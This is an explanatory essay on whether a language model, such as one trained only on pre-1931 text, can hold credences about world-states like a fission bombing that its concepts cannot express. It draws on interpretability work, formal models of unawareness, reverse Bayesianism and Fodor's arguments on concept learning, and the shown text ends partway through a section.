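# Can a language model have beliefs about states of the world that its internal representations cannot express?

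## What the question asks

A large language model is a computer program that takes text and calculates how likely each possible next word is. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on large language models. Engineers train a model by feeding it an enormous amount of text and gradually adjusting its internal numbers so that it gives a higher probability to the word that comes next. Nobody programs in facts about the things the text describes. Even so, researchers who examine trained models find internal activity that tracks grammar, colours, directions and the pieces on a game board, and some conclude that a model can have beliefs about the world.

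A belief needs concepts, and a model gets its concepts from its training. The set of concepts a mind or model uses to describe the world is its ontology, and ontologies have gaps. For example, a model whose training text stops at the end of 1930 would have read nothing about nuclear fission, the splitting of an atom's nucleus into lighter ones, which chemists and physicists discovered in December 1938. "A fission bomb has destroyed a city" describes a world-state, meaning a way the world could be, specified in enough detail for the question at hand. Can this model consider that world-state likely or unlikely, and could news of it surprise the model? Or does a model that cannot express the state have no attitude to it at all?

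Models roughly like this exist. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a model with 13 billion parameters (adjustable internal numbers) that they trained on 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of English text from before 1931. Their filter let some later facts through, including details of the Second World War and the division of Germany, so the running example imagines a similar model with cleaner training data.

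### From text to probabilities

Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, trace how a language model processes the prompt "The cat sat on the". The program splits the text into tokens and replaces each token with an embedding, which is a long list of numbers. At first, the list for "cat" contains no information about its neighbours. The lists then pass through many layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, so the list for "sat" can include the information that "cat" came just before it. A small neural network then reworks each list. The model uses the last token's final list to calculate the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next, presumably giving "mat" a high probability and "aardvark" a low one. The numbers passing through the layers are the model's internal activity. They last only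 as long as the calculation, whereas the weights, which are the numbers adjusted during training, stay fixed while people use the model.

The probability of a whole sentence follows by multiplication. If the sentence consists of tokens t₁ to tₙ, then

P(t₁ … tₙ) = P(t₁) × P(t₂ | t₁) × … × P(tₙ | t₁ … tₙ₋₁)

where the bar means "given". Suppose the prompt is "What destroyed the city was" and the text continues "a single bomb". With invented figures, let the model give "a" a probability of 1/4, then "single" 1/16, then "bomb" 1/8. The continuation as a whole has a probability of 1/512. Its surprisal is minus the logarithm, to base 2, of the probability the model gave to what then occurred: here 9 bits, which is also the sum of the three tokens' own surprisals, 2 + 4 + 3. Long texts pile up more bits than short ones, so researchers often divide by length, as *A Language Model from 1913* (2026)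 does in comparing text from before and after various models' cutoff years.

The last step of the calculation gives every token, and therefore every string of tokens, a probability above zero. So our 1930 model assigns some probability to the string "nuclear fission destroyed the city". That probability is assigned to the text, and whether the model also has some attitude to what the text describes is a separate question.

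### Credence

The usual measure of such an attitude is credence, a degree of belief in a proposition, expressed as a subjective probability between 0 and 1. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of someone with credence 0.25 that it will rain today.

Philosophers generally hold that rational credences behave like probabilities, which are assigned to propositions about a set of possibilities. The collection of propositions must be closed, meaning that if it contains A, it contains not-A, and if it contains A and B, it contains "A or B". Such a collection is called an algebra. A probability function gives each proposition in it a number no lower than 0, and gives 1 to the proposition that covers every possibility. If A and B exclude each other, then P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B). Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) note in *Standards for Belief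 Representations in LLMs* that decision theory and formal epistemology typically require degrees of belief to cover an algebra. The encyclopedia entry *Bayesian Epistemology* also divides up the space of possibilities before it turns to the rules for credences.

Having no credence in a proposition is different from having credence 0 in it. Imagine somebody in 1930 who learns that a city lies in ruins and divides the possible causes into earthquake (0.3), fire (0.5) and bombardment (0.2). These credences add up to 1, with none assigned to fission, because this person has no concept of it. Giving fission a credence of 0 would mean being certain that fission did *not* destroy the city, which also requires the concept. Someone without the concept has neither the proposition nor its negation. Lacking a proposition altogether, as opposed to considering it and being unsure, is called unawareness.

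In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) propose a way to calculate a model's credences from its token probabilities. They argue that a conversion is needed because a next-token probability measures how likely a token is to appear in a text. Their method is to ask the model "Is it the case that p?", add up the probabilities of all the ways of assenting, and divide by the total for assenting and dissenting together. If "yes" gets 0.06 and "no" gets 0.02, and we ignore the other ways of answering, the credence in p is 0.06/0.08, or 0.75. This method would produce a number for any question anyone can type, including a question about fission put to the 1930 model, so the number cannot by itself show that the model has a proposition about fission to be confident in.

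### Features, probes and sparse autoencoders

In this report, a representation is an internal state of the model that carries information about something and plays a part in the model's processing. A feature is a recurring pattern of activity that stands for one property or concept. In the simplest picture, the thousands of numbers at a layer define a point in a space, and a feature is a direction in that space. The further the point lies along the direction, the more strongly the feature is present. Chalmers discusses a feature of this kind in Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model from 2024. It becomes active when a text mentions the Golden Gate Bridge or a picture shows it, and when researchers amplified it, the model began to talk obsessively about the bridge. But features mostly stand for concepts, whereas the object of a belief is a whole proposition. Chalmers points out that the concepts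 *kill* and *humans* might both be active whether the system is representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans".

A probe is a small model trained to read a property off another model's internal activity. In the standard example, Li and colleagues trained a language model only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, with no description of the board or the rules. They then trained probes to identify from the model's activity whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, and the probes were wrong only 1.7% of the time. Because a probe might recover the list of moves from the activity and work out the board by itself, researchers also edit the activity, for example by changing a square from black to white, and check whether the model's next moves change accordingly. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that if they do, the model itself is using what the probe found. Probes are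 of limited use for the present question because somebody has to choose the property in advance and supply examples with the right answers. Even then, a probe may detect something that is only correlated with the property.

Sparse autoencoders need no such list. An autoencoder is a two-layer network that takes in a model's activity and learns to reproduce it. "Sparse" means that the middle layer has a very large number of units but can use only a few at a time, so each unit tends to settle on one recurring pattern. The largest autoencoder in the Claude 3 Sonnet work had 34 million units, and Chalmers says that only about 100 were active at once. Just under half of the units seemed to have an intelligible meaning, although Claude itself did the interpreting. Only a little over half of London's 32 boroughs seemed to have their own unit, and Chalmers thinks that a larger autoencoder with more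 training might find many of the missing concepts. The lack of a unit for a concept is therefore only weak evidence that the model doesn't represent it.

### Three senses of "inexpressible"

A world-state is expressible for a model if the model can encode it with one feature or a combination of features. Calling a state inexpressible can mean three different things, and much of the disagreement comes from confusing them.

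*No single feature stands for it.* The 1930 model almost certainly has no feature for fission bombs, because nothing in its training text would have led it to form one. This is a mild limitation. People also lack single words for most of what they think about, and they use phrases instead.

*No combination of existing features picks it out.* Texts from before 1931 discuss atoms, radium, bombs and ruined cities, and H. G. Wells even described "atomic bombs" in a 1914 novel. But his bombs blaze continuously, with a half-life of seventeen days, so a model that combined *atomic* with *bomb* might represent Wells's weapon instead of the fission bomb. A combination has to be specific enough to distinguish the fission bomb from similar weapons. The description "a bomb in which the nuclei of heavy atoms split, each setting off others" seems specific enough, and all its words were available in 1930,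 but that doesn't show that the model's features can combine to encode its meaning.

*The model could not come to encode it even after reading an explanation.* Here one puts a few pages of physics into the prompt and leaves the weights unchanged, since further training on modern textbooks would produce a different model with a different ontology. Language models do use new information from a prompt for the length of a conversation. The state is inexpressible in this sense if, after the explanation, the model's activity still does not distinguish a fission bomb from, say, a very large load of ordinary explosive in any way that affects its later output. Repeating the new words would not be enough to show that the model encodes the state. Fission seems unlikely to be inexpressible in this sense, which is the most severe, at least if people are any guide. Before the discovery, the chemist Ida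 Noddack had suggested that uranium nuclei might be breaking into large fragments, and the physicist Otto Robert Frisch took the name "fission" from the division of living cells.

A model may have no single feature for a state of the world but still represent that state with a combination of features. If it doesn't yet have such a combination, it may acquire one from a page of explanation.

### What would make an internal state a belief

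Suppose that the 1930 model does encode the fission world-state in one of these ways. It does not yet follow that the model believes anything about it. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for calling an internal state belief-like, each of which a state can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- Accuracy: what one decodes from the state is mostly true, on questions where the model's training should have led it to the truth.
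- Coherence: the decoded beliefs roughly obey logic or the rules of probability, stay the same when someone rephrases the sentence, and extend to logical combinations such as "A and B".
- Uniformity: the same method of decoding works across subjects, for cities as well as for numbers.
- Use: the model relies on the state, in the way one relies on a belief, to determine its output.

Accuracy helps little with fission, since nobody would expect a model of 1930 to be right about it. Coherence is more promising because one can check it without knowing the answer. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but credences in "even" and "odd" should still add up to 1. The same check would apply to "a fission bomb destroyed the city" and its negation. Passing it would prove little because, as Herrmann and Levinstein warn, many structures other than belief are coherent. This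 is why they want the standards taken together.

One can also look for beliefs in behaviour. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) put 16 differently worded questions and decisions to models about each of 500 cases in three settings: screening patients for kidney disease, spotting the werewolf in a party game, and forecasting social-science experiments. From some of a model's answers they inferred one number per case, a supposed degree of belief, and used it to predict the other answers. For highly capable models the predictions put outcomes in the right order roughly 80 to 95% of the time, and for weaker models they did much worse. According to research cited in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026), models cannot report credences that satisfy the basic axioms of probability. That is in slight tension with Smolin and Wilder's result, but the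 two are compatible if the reports are noisy readings of one underlying number, much as human reports are. Smolin and Wilder asked about states that ordinary words describe, so their result does not settle the fission case.

Hofweber and colleagues raise a different doubt. They grant that a model's internal states may represent the world but deny that this makes them beliefs. Someone who imagines being head chef at a French restaurant represents something false without making a mistake, but a false belief is defective simply because it is false. If a model has only learned to predict text, the standard for its states is how well they help with prediction, not whether they are true. A false but simple picture of the world could meet that standard. They argue that further training that rewards truthful answers can change the standard, and that a camera or training text chosen for its truth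 might do so too. On this view, a model trained only to predict text has no beliefs about fission or Paris, and giving it the concepts it lacks would not change that.

In reply to a related argument, Herrmann and Levinstein say that one cannot infer how a system works from what its makers trained it to do. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, yet humans track the truth at least some of the time. This is a good answer to anyone who denies that models track truth, but a weaker one to Hofweber and colleagues, who can accept that models do so and still ask what makes an untrue state a mistake.

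Chalmers proposes a way to proceed without settling this first. He interprets AI systems through propositional attitudes, such as believing a proposition, wanting it to be true or assigning it a probability, and he uses the term loosely enough that having such attitudes does not require a mind. In this sense, even a thermostat has a goal and represents the temperature. His long-term aim is a "thought log", a running list of a system's attitudes and their contents. He adds that some entries might concern propositions that neither our language nor the system's can express, and that recording them, even imperfectly, may require new notation.

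There are three main answers to what the 1930 model can believe about the burning city. The first is that a missing concept means no belief, so a model without the concept of fission has no credence, high or low, about a fission bomb. The second is that the model can combine concepts it knows, such as atoms, splitting, bombs and cities, into a proposition it can be confident or doubtful about. The third is that the model may encode the state in concepts of its own that have no ready counterpart among ours (an ontology mismatch), so the hard part is for us to recognise the belief.

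## The view that without a concept there is no credence

On this view, a mind that cannot form a proposition about fission has no credence in any such proposition. The view is most plausible when "inexpressible" means that no combination of existing concepts picks out the world-state. The economist Burkhard Schipper describes unawareness as a lack of conception rather than a lack of information. Information can rule out possibilities a mind already conceives of, but it cannot add new ones. *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence* (Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum, 2021) builds on Schipper's distinction.

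### Why updating cannot add a possibility

The standard rule for learning is conditionalisation. When you learn that E is true, your new credence in any proposition X should equal your old credence in X given E:

P_new(X) = P(X | E) = P(X and E) / P(E)

Suppose the person in 1930 who considered earthquake, fire and bombardment learns that there was no earthquake. Their credences in fire (0.5) and bombardment (0.2) add up to 0.7, and dividing each by 0.7 gives new credences of about 0.71 and 0.29. The credence they had in earthquake has moved to the other two possibilities on the list.

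Let X and Y be the only possibilities on someone's list, so that P(X or Y) = 1, and let Z be a possibility that excludes both. If the person adds Z and keeps the old credences, Z has to get 0, because X and Y already take up all the probability. No later evidence can raise it. "Z and E" can't be more probable than Z alone, so P(Z and E) = 0, and P(Z | E) = 0 / P(E) = 0 for any E with a positive probability. If E is "neither X nor Y", then P(E) = 0 and P(Z | E) is undefined.

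Richard Jeffrey extended conditionalisation to uncertain evidence, but his rule takes a weighted average of the old conditional credences, so a proposition for which these are all zero stays at zero. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, therefore treat becoming aware of something as a change to the space of possibilities rather than an update within it.

### The impossibility result

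Economists met the same problem when they tried to model people who sign contracts without foreseeing what could go wrong. Someone having a house built, for example, may never consider that city rules might forbid the planned driveway. A standard model of what such a person knows starts with a set Ω of states, each specifying every relevant fact. An event is a set of states, so "it rains" is the set of states in which it rains. K(E) is the set of states in which the person knows that E has happened, and U(E) is the set of states in which the person is unaware of E.

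Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998), in *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness*, placed three conditions on unawareness:

- Plausibility: someone who is unaware of E does not know E, and does not know that they don't know it.
- KU introspection: nobody knows that they are unaware of E in particular. One can know that one has missed something, but not which thing.
- AU introspection: someone who is unaware of E is also unaware of being unaware of E.

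They then added necessitation, a common assumption that a person always knows Ω, the event that covers every state. This amounts to knowing that tautologies such as "it rains or it doesn't" are true. The contradiction then follows in four steps.

1. Suppose that in some state a person is unaware of E. By AU introspection, the person is also unaware of the event U(E).
2. Plausibility applies to U(E) as it does to any other event, so the person does not know that they don't know U(E).
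3. By KU introspection, nobody knows U(E) in any state. "The person does not know U(E)" is therefore true in every state, which makes it the same event as Ω.
4. So the person does not know Ω. Necessitation rules this out, and hence there is no state in which anyone is unaware of anything.

In symbols, with ¬ for "not" and ⊆ for "is contained in":

U(E) ⊆ U(U(E)) ⊆ ¬K(¬K(U(E))) = ¬K(Ω) = ∅

Weaker assumptions about knowledge do not help much. If we require only that someone who knows E also knows whatever E implies, then a person who is unaware of one event knows nothing. If we instead require a person to know Ω only when they are aware of at least one event, then anyone unaware of one event is unaware of all of them.

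An example about Sherlock Holmes's companion Watson shows how a model can seem to capture unawareness but fail. If a man breaks in, the dog barks; if a dog breaks in, the cat howls; if nobody does, the night is silent. Watson understands a bark or a howl but draws no conclusion from silence, so when the night is silent he still considers all three states possible. In that state he doesn't know that a man broke in, and doesn't know that he doesn't know it, which looks like unawareness. But Dekel and colleagues found that in this model Watson is *aware* of being unaware of the human intruder, which AU introspection forbids.

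Dekel and colleagues trace the problem to two assumptions. One is that every state is a real possibility, in which each proposition is either true or false. The other is that if two propositions are true in exactly the same states, a person who knows one knows the other, and a person who is aware of one is aware of the other. A standard model uses the same states to represent the world as the economist describes it and as the person does. But someone who has never thought of fission should not have in mind states that specify whether fission occurred. Dekel and colleagues suggest allowing subjective states in which such a proposition is neither true nor false. In *Interactive Unawareness* (2004), Heifetz, Meier and Schipper later built a model that allows unawareness. It replaces the single state space with many, some with richer vocabularies than others.

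The title of the 1998 paper somewhat overstates its result. Fritz and Lederman (2015), in *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness*, point out that the proof needs the three conditions to hold in every state, including those used only to represent what the person considers possible. They constructed a standard three-state model in which the conditions hold at the state representing the actual situation, and the person is unaware of something in that state.

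However, they also proved a new impossibility result whose conditions need to hold only at that one state. Suppose that anyone aware of "A and B" is aware of both A and B, and that anyone aware of not-A is aware of A. A person who is aware of "earthquake" is then aware of Ω, because "earthquake" covers the same states as "earthquake and Ω". Ω is the negation of the empty event, so the person is also aware of the empty event. The empty event covers the same states as "the empty event and fission", so the person is aware of fission.

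Fritz and Lederman reply that awareness can mean attending to something, having the concepts for it, or being able to process it, and that in some of these senses a person can be aware of "A and B" without being aware of both parts. This is believable for attention but much less so for concepts, since anyone who has the concepts for "the city burned and the mayor fled" has the concepts for "the city burned". A single set of fully specified states therefore still looks like the wrong model of unawareness that comes from lacking concepts, which is the kind that matters here.

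### Keeping the old ratios

If conditionalisation cannot bring in a new possibility, another rule has to govern how someone's credences change when one arrives. In 2013 the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed one called reverse Bayesianism. In their model, as Chakravarty and colleagues set it out, a state specifies which consequence each available act would have, so two acts with two possible consequences each give four states. When someone discovers a new consequence, the list of states grows, and the old states give up probability to the new ones in proportion to what they had, which keeps the ratios between the old states the same. The rule is called "reverse" because conditioning the new credences on the old list of states gives back the old credences.

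Pettigrew (2022), in *How Should your Beliefs Change When your Awareness Grows?*, uses the example of guessing the politics of a friend, Jan. You sort people into liberals, centrists and conservatives, and your credences for Jan are 3/12, 2/12 and 7/12. If you learn that Jan is not a conservative, conditionalisation gives 3/5 for liberal and 2/5 for centrist. Suppose instead that you learn nothing about Jan but acquire the concept of a *leftist*, which you take to exclude the other three. The table applies reverse Bayesianism to this case, with two invented credences for the new category.

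| | Leftist | Liberal | Centrist | Conservative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | none | 3/12 | 2/12 | 7/12 |
| After, if leftist gets 1/4 | 4/16 | 3/16 | 2/16 | 7/16 |
| After, if leftist gets 1/2 | 12/24 | 3/24 | 2/24 | 7/24 |

Both new rows keep the ratio of 3 to 2 to 7, so the rule permits either. It does not constrain how much the new category receives. Chakravarty and colleagues show that one can calculate all the remaining probabilities if the outcomes of different acts are independent, but someone must still supply the probability of the new outcome.

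Adding *leftist* is an expansion, because the new category lies outside all the old ones. A refinement splits an old category. Suppose you began with only "left" (0.8) and "right" (0.2), and then learned to distinguish libertarians from authoritarians. You might split your credence in "left" into 0.5 for libertarian and 0.3 for authoritarian, and your credence in "right" into 0.1 for each. Under reverse Bayesianism, the totals for left and right stay at 0.8 and 0.2.

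Which of the two happens depends on how the person had divided up the possibilities. If in 1930 they took "bombardment" to mean shells and ordinary explosives, a fission bomb is a new possibility, and it takes probability from earthquake and fire as well as from bombardment. If they took "bombardment" to mean any attack with bombs, a fission bomb is a new kind of bombardment, and its probability comes out of the 0.2 already assigned to bombardment.

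### Where the rule breaks down

Even a simple refinement can make it reasonable to change the ratios between your old credences. Pettigrew imagines that you know nothing about how common different political positions are, so you give credence 1/3 each to Jan being a liberal, a centrist and a conservative. You then learn that there are two kinds of liberal, classical liberals and ordoliberals. Since you still have no relevant information, you might give each of the four positions 1/4, as you would have if you had known of all four from the start. Your credence that Jan is a liberal then rises to 1/2, twice your credence that Jan is a conservative. Pettigrew rejects the objection that the two kinds of liberal are mere subcategories and should share the original 1/3. He argues that political labels have no fixed hierarchy, partly because movements benefit when people treat their position as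 a main category.

Mahtani (2021), in *Awareness Growth and Dispositional Attitudes*, describes a case that is partly a refinement and partly an expansion. You are staying with Bob, who shares a flat with his landlord, and you hear singing from the shower. Your credence is 0.5 that the landlord is singing and 0.5 that Bob is. Bob is the only tenant you know of, so your credence that a tenant is singing is also 0.5. Then it occurs to you that there might be another tenant. If your credences in "Bob is singing" and "a tenant is singing" have to keep their ratio, they remain equal, so you have to give a credence of 0 to the other tenant singing, even though you can now think of that possibility.

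One could apply the rule only to the most specific possibilities, the landlord and Bob. They might each drop to 0.4 and leave 0.2 for the other tenant, which seems sensible. But Mahtani then gives a case with the same structure that needs the opposite treatment. Somebody is about to toss a fair coin, and you think that the tails side always shows a lion. You give heads 0.5 and the lion 0.5. You then find out that some of these coins show Stonehenge instead. If heads and the lion keep their ratio, they might again drop to 0.4 each, and you would expect a fair coin to land tails 60% of the time. Heads should stay at 0.5, and only your credence in the lion should fall. Your original credences and their logical relations were the same in both cases, so no rule based on those alone can get both right.

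Steele and Stefánsson object more generally that a new idea can be evidence about old ones. Nineteenth-century physicists could compare the hypothesis that the measured speed of light is always the same with the hypothesis that it depends on how fast the observer is moving. When they later heard of Einstein's special theory of relativity and came to accept it, their relative confidence in those two hypotheses rightly changed.

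In another of their examples, you are wondering whether tonight's foreign film is a thriller or a comedy, and you give each a credence of 0.5 (the numbers here are invented). Then you realise that films also differ in how difficult their language is. You think the cinema's owner is simple-minded and has probably chosen a film with easy language (0.8), and you expect a thriller with probability 0.7 if the language is easy and 0.3 if it is hard. Your credence in a thriller becomes 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62.

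A defender of reverse Bayesianism could say that you first become aware of language difficulty, which leaves the ratio unchanged, and then change the ratio through ordinary learning. Steele and Stefánsson reply that nothing would cause this supposed learning, because you received no new information after the idea occurred to you.

They also consider a more cautious rule, which would hold credences fixed on the assumption that one of the old possibilities is true. In a refinement, the old possibilities still cover everything, so this rule would leave every old credence unchanged, and the film example counts against it too. They leave open whether the rule holds for expansions.

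They explain these failures by arguing that a change in awareness changes every possibility at once. They define a possibility as an assignment of true or false to each basic proposition that a person is aware of. After you think of language difficulty, every possibility has to include a value for it, and "the film is a thriller" corresponds to a completely new set of possibilities. A conservative rule would keep whatever the experience had not affected, but there is no clear boundary around what it affected. They conclude that there is no general notion of conservative change when awareness grows, because no formula can identify the unaffected part in advance. Some responses are still unreasonable, and they accept that the old ratios survive when the new idea is irrelevant to the old comparison.

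Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) loosened the original rule so that a discovery can also rule out states that a person used to consider possible. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, makes a different repair, aimed at Mahtani's cases, by dividing the change into two stages. First the person revises the list of propositions and decides which new ones count as the same as old ones. Only then do credences extend to the new list. In the shower example, "Bob" and "a tenant" used to pick out the same possibility and now pick out different ones, so the person has to decide which of them continues the old one before there is any ratio to preserve. For the coin, one would presumably match the old possibility with tails and not with the lion. Roussos's model doesn't specify how people choose these matches. He proposes that they disturb their earlier reasoning as little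 as possible, works this out for a special case and calls the proposal partial. The repair keeps the formula, but the results now depend heavily on a judgement about matches that has to be made before the formula applies.

Pettigrew reached a similarly loose result by examining six arguments for conditionalisation. The arguments all support the same rule when a person gains evidence, but when a person becomes aware of something new, the arguments support different rules, ranging from no constraint to an implausibly strict one.

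Mahtani thinks that some of these difficulties count against the whole approach. If the old credences don't determine the new ones, perhaps you already had an attitude to the other tenant, namely a disposition to be more or less surprised by the news. But Mahtani does not extend this claim to radically new concepts, where the view is strongest.

### "Something I have not thought of"

The obvious reply is that a sensible person reserves some probability for the hypothesis that something not on the list is true, which philosophers call the catch-all. The person in 1930 could give it 0.1 and reduce the other three in proportion, to 0.27 for earthquake, 0.45 for fire and 0.18 for bombardment. Fission could then get its probability from the catch-all, and conditionalisation would no longer leave it at 0.

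The trouble starts when evidence arrives. Suppose that witnesses report a single flash, and that survivors fall ill weeks later. To update, one needs the likelihood of these reports under each hypothesis, meaning how probable they would be if that hypothesis were true. Let it be 0.001 for an earthquake, 0.002 for a fire and 0.005 for bombardment. Multiplying by the credences gives 0.00027, 0.0009 and 0.0009, which add up to 0.00207. If L is the likelihood of the reports under the catch-all, then

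P(catch-all | reports) = 0.1 × L / (0.1 × L + 0.00207)

The probability of the catch-all rises to about 96% with L = 0.5, reaches about 33% with L = 0.01, and falls to about 5% with L = 0.001. Choosing between these values of L requires averaging the likelihoods under the hypotheses that make up the catch-all, weighted by how probable each one is given the catch-all, but nobody has thought of those hypotheses. The odds between fire and bombardment don't depend on L, and they move from 5:2 in favour of fire to even.

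Steele and Stefánsson also doubt that the catch-all is well defined for the person who is supposed to hold it. "Everything else" means everything in some complete set of possibilities that isn't on the list, and the person has no access to the complete set. They grant that people can have credences in such vague propositions but don't think rationality requires them to.

De Canson (2024), in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, defends the catch-all by arguing that one can know quite a lot about "something else" without knowing what it is. If a friend who loves experimental literature gives you a wrapped book, you may be fairly sure that it is neither a novel nor a poetry collection, even if you can't name another genre. A physicist who knows how many past theories failed may reasonably expect the present ones to fail too. It can also be hard to assign probabilities to ordinary hypotheses, so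 difficulty alone is no reason to exclude the catch-all. Also, anyone whose credences cover an algebra and who considers "a novel or poetry" must have a credence in its negation. On this account, every growth in awareness is a refinement. When you learn about short stories, you split "other" into "short stories" and "something else still".

This is a good answer to the claim that nobody can ever have a reasonable credence in a catch-all. It helps less with L, because you can know that your theories will probably fail without knowing how well their unknown successor predicts a flash and a delayed illness. It also does not give the person a credence in fission. De Canson says that before you learn about short stories, you cannot tell them apart from the other unfamiliar genres, and your credence belongs to all of them together. Similarly, a person in 1930 with a credence of 0.1 in "something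 else" does not divide it between fission bombs and, say, an unknown gas. Defenders of the catch-all and of "no concept, no credence" can agree on that.

*Awareness of Unawareness* (Karni and Vierø, 2014) develops this idea into a theory of choice for people who expect to discover things they can't yet imagine. It adds an extra consequence, x, to the known ones, meaning "none of the above". Suppose that two medicines can each succeed or fail, which gives four states. If either medicine might also have a side effect nobody has foreseen, x becomes a third possible outcome for each, and there are nine states, five of which include x.

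Karni and Vierø infer credences and values from people's choices, so somebody must be able to settle every bet afterwards. One can promise "whatever new outcome turns up" in a state where one does turn up, but nobody can promise to deliver x in a state where both medicines simply succeed or fail, because x has no definite meaning there. From choices among bets that can be settled, they derive both a probability that something unknown will happen and a "utility of the unknown", which is higher for people excited by the prospect than for people who fear it.

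Once someone discovers a particular side effect, it joins the list, and x stands for whatever is still unknown. The probability of further surprises can then fall, as it did when explorers filled in the map of the Earth. It can also stay the same or rise. Karni and Vierø give the discovery of the structure of DNA as a case where people's sense of their own ignorance grew. *An intertemporal model of growing awareness* (Vierø, 2021) extends the approach to decisions over long periods.

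The model shows that people can act sensibly on the thought that they are missing something. But the patient can bet only that *some* unforeseen effect will appear, and can't bet on liver damage in particular until it is on the list.

### What the view implies for a trained network

On this view, a network has no credence in the fission world-state if no combination of its features can encode that state, whatever probabilities it gives to sentences about fission. Evidence in a prompt could only shift credence among the possibilities the network already encodes. The network might give some probability to "a cause unknown to science", but that would be an attitude to that broad proposition and not to fission. If it acquired the concept, from an explanation or from more training, its earlier credences would not determine how confident it should be in fission.

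The impossibility theorem does not apply directly to a network that someone is questioning. Dekel and colleagues say that a doctor fifty years earlier was unaware of AIDS because she did not foresee such a disease. If someone had asked her what AIDS was, she would have known that she didn't know, and the theorem's plausibility condition would fail. Typing the word "fission" puts the 1930 model in the same position as the doctor who has heard the question. Only the simpler argument, that a credence needs a proposition, carries over to the model.

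That argument depends on where propositions come from, and the formal models take them as given. Steele and Stefánsson treat "French" and "thriller" as basic units that can be joined with "and", "or" and "not". Joining "atoms have nuclei" and "a bomb fell" in these ways cannot produce "a bomb fell in which nuclei split", because that requires taking the two sentences apart and recombining the concepts inside them. People do this all the time, and most of the examples in this literature depend on it. The guest in Bob's flat, for instance, knew what a tenant was and simply hadn't thought of another one. Opponents of the view hold that a mind has a stock of concepts and ways of combining them, rather than a fixed list of propositions, and so can form a proposition about a fission bomb the first time anyone describes one.

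## The view that combining known concepts is enough

Most people have never wondered whether elephants despise bowling, but anyone who understands the words can consider the idea at once. Philosophers call this the productivity of thought. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006), thought also seems to be systematic, in that someone who can think that Mengzi repudiated Gaozi can normally also think that Gaozi repudiated Mengzi. Both are easy to explain if thoughts have parts that a mind can rearrange. A thousand concepts can form a billion ordered sequences of three, if repeats are allowed. Most of these are nonsense, but even a small share of them is far more than a thousand thoughts.

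On this view, the 1930 model can have a credence about a fission bomb if it can combine the concepts of nuclei, splitting and bombs. A world-state is then inexpressible only if no combination of the model's features picks it out, which should be much rarer than having no single feature for it.

### Fodor's argument that nobody learns a new concept

The philosopher Jerry Fodor agreed that thoughts have parts, but from 1975 onwards he argued that learning can never extend what a mind can think. *Radical Concept Nativism* (Laurence and Margolis, 2002) illustrates his argument with a common type of experiment. The experimenter secretly chooses a concept, such as green, and calls it "flurg". A volunteer sorts cards into flurg and not flurg, and the experimenter says whether each choice is right. The volunteer might first guess that "flurg" means "circle" and later settle on "green". But nobody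 can test the guess that flurg things are green without already having the concept of green, so the volunteer has learned what the word means without gaining a new concept.

The general argument goes like this:

1. Acquiring a concept counts as learning only if experience provides evidence about what the concept applies to. If a blow to the head happened to give you a concept, you would not have learned it.
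2. The only way to use evidence like this is to form hypotheses and test them.
3. To test a hypothesis about what a concept applies to, the learner has to be able to represent the hypothesis, which takes a concept with the same content.
4. If that content is a combination of concepts the learner already has, the learner could express it all along. If it isn't, the learner cannot state the hypothesis.
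5. Therefore, learning never enables a mind to express something it could not express before.

For a similar reason, conditionalisation cannot add a possibility, because evidence only shifts probability among hypotheses already being considered. Rule and Piantadosi (2025), in *The End of Radical Concept Nativism*, point out that the argument also applies to neural networks. A network's design determines all the values its weights could take, and training only selects among them.

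Step 5 does little harm to the view that combination is enough, because that view never needed learning to extend what a mind can express. Fodor's 1981 argument is a greater threat. He argued that almost every concept with a one-word name is primitive, meaning not built from other concepts, because attempts to define such concepts keep failing. Take the verb "paint". If it means "cover a surface with paint", then a paint factory that explodes and covers bystanders in paint has painted them. If the definition requires an agent, then you paint your shoes when you kick over a bucket of paint and it covers them. Requiring the agent to intend it doesn't help either, because Michelangelo intentionally covered the ceiling of the Sistine Chapel with paint, but he was painting a picture on the ceiling, not painting the ceiling. If most concepts are like this, a mind that lacks one cannot make up for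 it with a description. Fodor concluded that nearly all of them, including the concept of a carburettor, must be innate.

Fission is a favourable case, however. Fodor exempted technical concepts deliberately designed to have definitions, such as *prime number*, and physicists introduced "fission" together with a description of what happens to the nucleus. If a model lacked the concept of painting, it might be harder to build that concept from ones the model already has.

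### Learning by assembling parts

In 2008 Fodor went further and claimed that nobody can learn even a complex concept such as *green or triangular*, because the hypothesis a learner tests would already contain it. Margolis and Laurence (2011), in *Learning Matters*, reply with the example of a dancer who misses the class on Maxwell's Rant, a Scottish country dance with eight moves. She watches the others, forms a description of the sequence, and corrects the mistakes she notices. Eventually only one move is missing, and on a last viewing she sees what it is. She now knows what the right description must be, and she puts it together only after that. She did all the testing before she had the complete concept, so learning it was not circular.

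If she were less sure, she would form the complete description first and check it afterwards. Margolis and Laurence say that learning would then include both acquiring the concept and confirming that it fits the dance.

They also deny that all learning involves testing hypotheses. Someone who has the concepts *black* and *swan* simply combines them on seeing a black swan for the first time. A student can acquire the concept of validity just by hearing a teacher say that an argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are true.

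The logic lesson is like putting a page of physics into a model's prompt, and some models that have never read about computers can learn to write simple programs from examples in a prompt. But the logic student already understands "premises" and "true". Part of the dispute is whether the 1930 model understands "nucleus" in the same way or only continues sentences about nuclei plausibly. The examples refute Fodor's 2008 claim but not his 1975 claim, because the dancer could have described that sequence of moves before she saw it.

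### The price of a concept without a name

Rule and Piantadosi accept that learning does not extend what people can express in principle, but they deny that this makes concept learning impossible. They distinguish between what a system could ever express, what it has built so far, and how fully it possesses a particular concept.

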